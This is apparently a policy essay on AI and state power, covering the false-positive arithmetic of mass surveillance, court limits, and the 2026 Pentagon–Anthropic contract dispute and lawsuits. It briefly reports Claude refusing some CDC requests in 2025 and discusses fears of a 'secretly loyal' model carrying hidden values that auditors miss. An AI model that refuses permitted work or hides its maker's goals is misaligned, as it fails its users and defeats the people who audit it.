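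The government would also need legal access. Federal law generally requires a warrant to intercept a private conversation, and Section 702 never allowed the agencies to target Americans. Amodei's idea of recording conversations in public places would avoid some of these rules but miss most of what people say. Encryption is a practical obstacle because a company that provides end-to-end encrypted messaging cannot read the messages or hand over their contents, although it may still have account details and connection records. A supplier might also refuse the work. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* describes how Anthropic would not agree to a Pentagon contract without a promise that its technology would not be used for domestic mass surveillance.

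These obstacles are mainly legal and political. Until recently, a government that overcame them still could not have read what it had collected. The cost of reading has fallen so far that it no longer offers much protection.

### 3.3 million wrong flags

A system that reads everything will also flag many innocent people. Suppose that 3,300 of the 330 million people in the United States are terrorists, and that the model flags all of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. It would wrongly flag about 3.3 million people, and only about one flag in a thousand would be correct.

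A model that produces 3.3 million flags is close to useless for counter-terrorism. If an investigator spent ten hours on each flag, the work would take 33 million hours. That would occupy more than 18,000 people for a year, and the FBI has fewer special agents than that. In the meantime, the real terrorists would be among the people not yet investigated. For even half the flags to be correct, the model could wrongly flag no more than one person in 100,000.

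The usual reply is that the government could check the flags again with a better model. At $2 per million tokens, rereading a year of one person's conversations would cost less than $10, or about $31 million for all 3.3 million people. The second check would help, but its errors would not be independent of the first check's, because someone like a novelist researching a bomb plot would look suspicious to both models. It would therefore probably leave many more innocent people flagged than the 33,000 expected if the second check had a 1% error rate and independent errors.

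A model that fails at finding terrorists could still be quite good at finding a government's critics, partly because critics are far more common. If a government that wanted to suppress dissent used the model to look for the 10% of the population who most disliked the president, it would flag 33 million people correctly and about 3 million wrongly, so 92% of the flags would be right.

Such a government might not mind flagging innocent people either. It can delay a passport, start a tax audit or send two officers to ask about a message without proving anything. People who heard that officers had visited an innocent neighbour would become more careful, as people did in Xinjiang. Arbitrary punishment can weaken deterrence, because people who expect trouble whatever they do have no reason to obey. But under these assumptions a critic would be 100 times as likely to be flagged as anyone else,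 so people would still have a reason to keep quiet.

An American president should still worry about the errors, mainly because of elections. The three million wrongly flagged people and their families would include some of his own voters. He could reduce the political damage by acting only on flags in places where his opponents live, and a model could identify those places too.

### Judges, juries and defence lawyers

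The strongest objection to the idea that AI would increase state capacity is that it would expand only one part of the legal system. A federal prosecutor who wants to imprison someone needs a grand jury to indict, a judge to preside and, if the defendant insists, 12 jurors who all agree. Congress has authorised 677 district judgeships. The law also generally requires a trial to begin within 70 days of the indictment or the defendant's first appearance. If the Justice Department used AI to file ten times as many cases, most of them would collapse unless nearly all the defendants pleaded guilty.

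In the 2022 fiscal year, about 90% of federal defendants pleaded guilty and only 2.3% went to trial. Many accept a deal because they could face a much longer sentence if they lost at trial. AI could add to this pressure by finding more charges for prosecutors to threaten. Defence lawyers are also scarce. The money for private lawyers who represent poor federal defendants ran out in July 2025, and the lawyers went unpaid for months. With AI as good as the prosecutors', defence lawyers could challenge more of the evidence, but they would need funding for it.

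A government may not need convictions, because a person under investigation can lose their job and spend several hundred thousand dollars on legal fees before any judge hears the case. Grand jurors can prevent a trial by refusing to indict, but by then the person has already been through the investigation.

Staffing limits the government least in immigration cases. Immigration judges are Justice Department employees, and the government dismissed or forced out around 100 of them in 2025. People in immigration court have no right to a lawyer at public expense, and expedited removal lets officers deport some people without any hearing before a judge. A president with much better software and a compliant Justice Department could therefore move against noncitizens far faster than against citizens, who can demand a jury.

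Courts have nevertheless blocked troop deployments in Portland and Chicago, dismissed the cases against Comey and James, and halted the transfer of tax records. The government obeyed the Supreme Court over Chicago, although it had argued that judges should defer to the president. But rulings can come too late. Judge Breyer took almost three months to rule on the troops' conduct in Los Angeles, and by then most of them had gone home. If AI lets agencies act against thousands of people in a week, judges will more often have to freeze a whole programme before they know the facts. The Supreme Court made that harder in June 2025, when it ruled in *Trump v. CASA* that federal judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions protecting everyone in the country. People can still seek broad relief through class actions and challenges to agency rules.

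## The Pentagon and Anthropic in 2026: legal power used against a lab

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop two restrictions on how the Pentagon could use the company's AI model, Claude. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to national security. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other. Critics of government AGI projects usually compare a state that owns the AI with a company that keeps it. In this dispute a government tried to dictate terms to a company it did not own, though nobody involved was trying to seize power.

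### The contract

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the lawsuits, set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

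Anthropic's terms were looser for military users than for the public. They permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits or see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so it relied on the Pentagon to follow them.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted to replace all of Anthropic's restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses", and on 9 January Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

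Amodei, its chief executive, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

### The ultimatum

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but added that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would label it a supply chain risk and stop it working with any federal agency or anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and make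 it supply Claude without the restrictions.

Lin pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since one implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the other that it is too important to do without. They make more sense as two ways to penalize Anthropic for refusing.

It is doubtful whether the Defense Production Act would have worked against Anthropic. The Act lets officials put defence orders ahead of a company's other orders, and anyone who wilfully disobeys can be jailed for up to a year. But the regulations generally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the supplier does not supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold an unrestricted Claude. The government never used the Act against the company, so no court has decided the question.

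Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump used Truth Social to order all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that relied on it. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. About an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that no business working with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

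Agencies began to obey within hours, before the formal paperwork was written. The Office of Personnel Management, for example, blocked access to Claude that day. Michael called Anthropic "hostile" in a four-page memo on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What the government could do, and what the company could do back

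Hegseth based the designation on two statutes. Congress passed the older one, Section 3252, when it was worried about attacks on military computer systems through a global supply chain. The other, Section 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

| Measure | What it does to a company | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Section 3252 | Shuts it out of contracts for the Pentagon's national security systems | There must be a risk of sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" |
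| Section 4713 | Removes its products from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon | Officials must find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available |
| Defense Production Act | Makes it accept defence orders and give them priority | Suppliers can reject some orders |
| The president's order to agencies | Ends its business with the whole federal government | The president may not use it to punish protected speech |
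| Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings | Cuts it off from every company that works with the military | Lin found that no statute authorised it |

A large private customer can stop buying from a supplier, but it cannot forbid its other suppliers to deal with that company or threaten the company with prosecution. After declaring Anthropic a danger, Hegseth even announced that it would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

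In response, Anthropic could refuse to sign, explain itself in public and go to court. It might also have stopped selling Claude, but that would not have disabled the copies the Pentagon was already running.

These measures can do harm before any judge rules on them. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that the full ban would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

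### The government's case

Trump and Hegseth mainly argued that the elected commander-in-chief should decide how the armed forces fight, and Hegseth accused "unelected tech executives" of trying to seize a veto over military operations. The clause he wanted would still have required the Pentagon to follow the law. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) makes a milder version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thinks that a supplier whose AI is critical to a mission creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

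Michael's objection was more practical. He told the court that Anthropic's leaders said in a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two restrictions. In his view, the Pentagon would then have needed a supplier's approval in the middle of an operation. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the military's use of Claude during active operations.

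Officers can't base plans on a tool that might become unavailable, and a phone call to a company is a poor way to settle policy during combat. But the call was a way to get around a restriction that the Pentagon would have known about in advance, and it could have planned to use another supplier's AI for those tasks. The executive had put the question to a software vendor, and Michael identified nothing that Anthropic did to stop the operation. Before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

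Michael also feared that Anthropic might tamper with Claude. At first he claimed that the company could shut the model off or alter it during an operation. Anthropic's staff testified that they had no access to a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly build its moral views into the next version of Claude.

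That fear resembles the danger of secretly loyal AI, and it has some basis, because auditors who can only query a model may miss what its maker has hidden. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new version before approving it, but those tests might not be enough. However, the argument applies equally to every lab. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and relied on its claim that it could no longer trust Anthropic.

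The government's lawyers had one real example of a model's built-in limits interfering with an agency's work. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency and its own partners to fix the problem. The court record contains no evidence of malice.

In November Michael gave a simpler reason. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him telling CNBC that Anthropic's terms forbade using Claude for weapons development and battlefield management. He said many of the Pentagon's suppliers make weapons, so a tool they could not use for their work was a risk to the supply chain. This complaint is much broader than the one in the court record, where the two sides had narrowed their disagreement to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

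### Two courts, two results

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March. It challenged the Section 3252 designation and the two social media orders in California, and the Section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military procurement during an active conflict. As Thubron explains in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*, civilian agencies could therefore keep using Claude, but Anthropic was still shut out of Pentagon work.

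On 27 August Lin gave her final judgment. She ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the company did not meet Section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk. The Pentagon had no record of any such concern before 27 February, and officials produced the factual basis for the designation one business day after Hegseth announced it. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had no authority to issue his order, along with some claims against agencies that had done nothing relevant or had taken only interim steps. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and buy from someone else.

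On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the case depended on a few words in Section 4713, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. The majority said the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

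Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" had to mean something hostile or deceptive, like the other verbs in the definition. Otherwise, she warned, the government could designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction it disliked.

The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because Section 3252 requires an adversary and Section 4713 does not. The judges in Washington said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions in her case, but they disagreed with her about why the Pentagon had acted. The Pentagon had kept negotiating after Anthropic publicly called for limits on military AI. The majority took this as evidence that the Pentagon acted because of the contract, not the criticism, while Lin thought it showed that officials never really believed the company was dangerous.

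Both explanations may be partly right. The disagreement over terms is enough to explain why the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, but not why Hegseth tried to stop other companies from buying Claude for work unrelated to the military. The D.C. Circuit did not have to explain that attempt because it was reviewing only the narrower designation.

### Where matters stood at the end of November

The Section 4713 designation remains in force, so the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

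In practice it is hard to tell which uses of Claude the ban covers. The National Law Review asks whether it reaches a contractor's accounting software that runs on Claude, and expects some contractors to drop Anthropic entirely to be safe. The lawful designation could therefore have some of the effect of the wider boycott that Lin struck down.

On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later, 17 former national security officials who had served presidents of both parties supported the company. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they called the process a sham and warned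 that it would let this and future administrations punish any company that fell out of favour.

The administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because that court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

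The dispute has not ruined Anthropic. The company listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November at $83, and they closed that day at $97.17. The judges in Washington had already cited its soaring valuation when they doubted that the designation had done it special harm. Lin, however, attributed the company's continued business with the government to her injunction. A smaller lab might not have survived until the courts resolved this disagreement.

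### One willing supplier is enough

Company ownership did little to keep AI out of the government's hands. The Pentagon already had copies of Claude when the talks failed, and Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the military later used Anthropic's models in the Iran war. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* relays an Al Jazeera report that American forces had used Claude in the January operation to capture Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

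A lab's refusal also has little effect if a competitor agrees. OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, according to a press report in the California court record. The same report reproduces a purported internal memo in which Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract. Either way, the deal let the Pentagon replace at least some of what it was giving up.

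President Yoon's plan in Seoul needed many officers to cooperate, but a government that wants to buy AI needs only one capable supplier to agree. If four labs could each supply what it wants, and each had an independent 50% chance of refusing, all four would refuse only about 6% of the time. If only one lab could supply it, the government would be refused half the time.

The labs' decisions are not fully independent, because publicly punishing one lab probably makes the others more likely to agree to the government's demands. Lin found, though, that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its criticism, not for its position on the contract. Employees can also push their labs to refuse, and staff from OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. Competition between labs makes it harder for one chief executive to take over the state, but it also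 makes it easier for the state to find a lab that will do as it asks.

The government's threats would matter more if one lab were far ahead of the others. The government could not then switch suppliers, so it would have a much stronger reason to use the Defense Production Act first and argue about the details in court later.

### Refusing, suing and training a model to refuse

The head of a government AI agency could not have resisted as Anthropic did. If the president told him to remove the same two restrictions, he could argue in private, resign or leak the order to the press. He could not sue the government for punishing his agency's speech, because under *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. A more independent body would have a stronger position, but Congress would have to create it, as it did with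 the Atomic Energy Commission.

Another advantage of a private company's refusal is that it produces evidence. The public learned what the Pentagon wanted, and the lawsuit put Michael's emails and memo into the court record. The same argument inside a classified project could have ended without Congress or voters hearing about it.

But lawsuits are useful mainly against slow changes. Seventeen days is quick for a federal court, but Yoon's martial law lasted only about six hours. A company would have time to object if a president removed checks one at a time, as in the executive coup scenario, but might not if the president had already declared an emergency. The D.C. Circuit's April order also suggests that judges will be reluctant to interfere with military procurement in wartime.

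Davidson and colleagues want developers to train military AI to refuse unlawful orders. Under the September ruling, the government might designate a lab for doing so, if training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulating it regardless of the reason. The lab could reply that an "all lawful uses" contract never covered unlawful orders. But Katsas wrote about functions that the Pentagon "deems contractually authorized and necessary", which leaves the first judgment to the Pentagon. The former officials foresee labs avoiding any safeguard that the Pentagon might dislike.

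The government could solve this by asking for the refusals in its contracts. A supplier could hardly be accused of manipulating a product it built to the customer's specification. But a president who wanted an army that obeyed him unconditionally would not ask for refusals, so Congress would have to require them.

### Should a supplier be able to overrule an elected government?

Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives is a serious argument, and it is close to Aschenbrenner's reason for putting superintelligence under a government chain of command. Amodei was not elected, and a company that could decide which wars its customers fought would hold political power that no constitution gave it. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a brief supporting the Pentagon cites Anthropic's own warnings about the threat frontier models pose to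 the world. If the technology is that dangerous, it is fair to ask why a company should set the terms for its use.

In February, Anthropic could refuse to sell its AI to the Pentagon, but it could not veto the Pentagon's use of AI, because the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. If a single lab had AI that nobody else could match, refusing to sell would amount to a veto. Every restriction in that lab's contracts would limit what the state could do, and the case for taking control of the lab would be much stronger.

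The "all lawful uses" standard also limits the Pentagon less than Hegseth suggested. The Pentagon can revise its own directive on autonomous weapons, and surveillance law has gaps such as the data broker loophole. A promise to obey the law therefore leaves much of the decision on both subjects with the executive rather than Congress. If Congress wrote the two restrictions into law, they would bind the Pentagon whichever lab it bought from, and no supplier would have to defend them.

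A government takeover of a lab would address the complaint about unelected executives, but it would also remove the only party in this dispute that could sue. The threat to use the Defense Production Act was a step in that direction. Anthropic would have remained privately owned, but the state would have decided what it sold and on what terms. Thayer's argument does not support going that far, because he accepts that a company may refuse to do business with the government.

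The government has meanwhile obtained some of the most advanced AI without forcing a lab to provide it. In April, while both lawsuits were under way, Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos, a new model with unusual hacking ability, and later gave government partners access to it. According to news reports in the California court record, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, started using it. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment". The executive order that Forethought mentions will also give parts of the government early access to frontier models. If labs that have seen what happened to Anthropic give a president their best models early, the president may have little need to own a lab.
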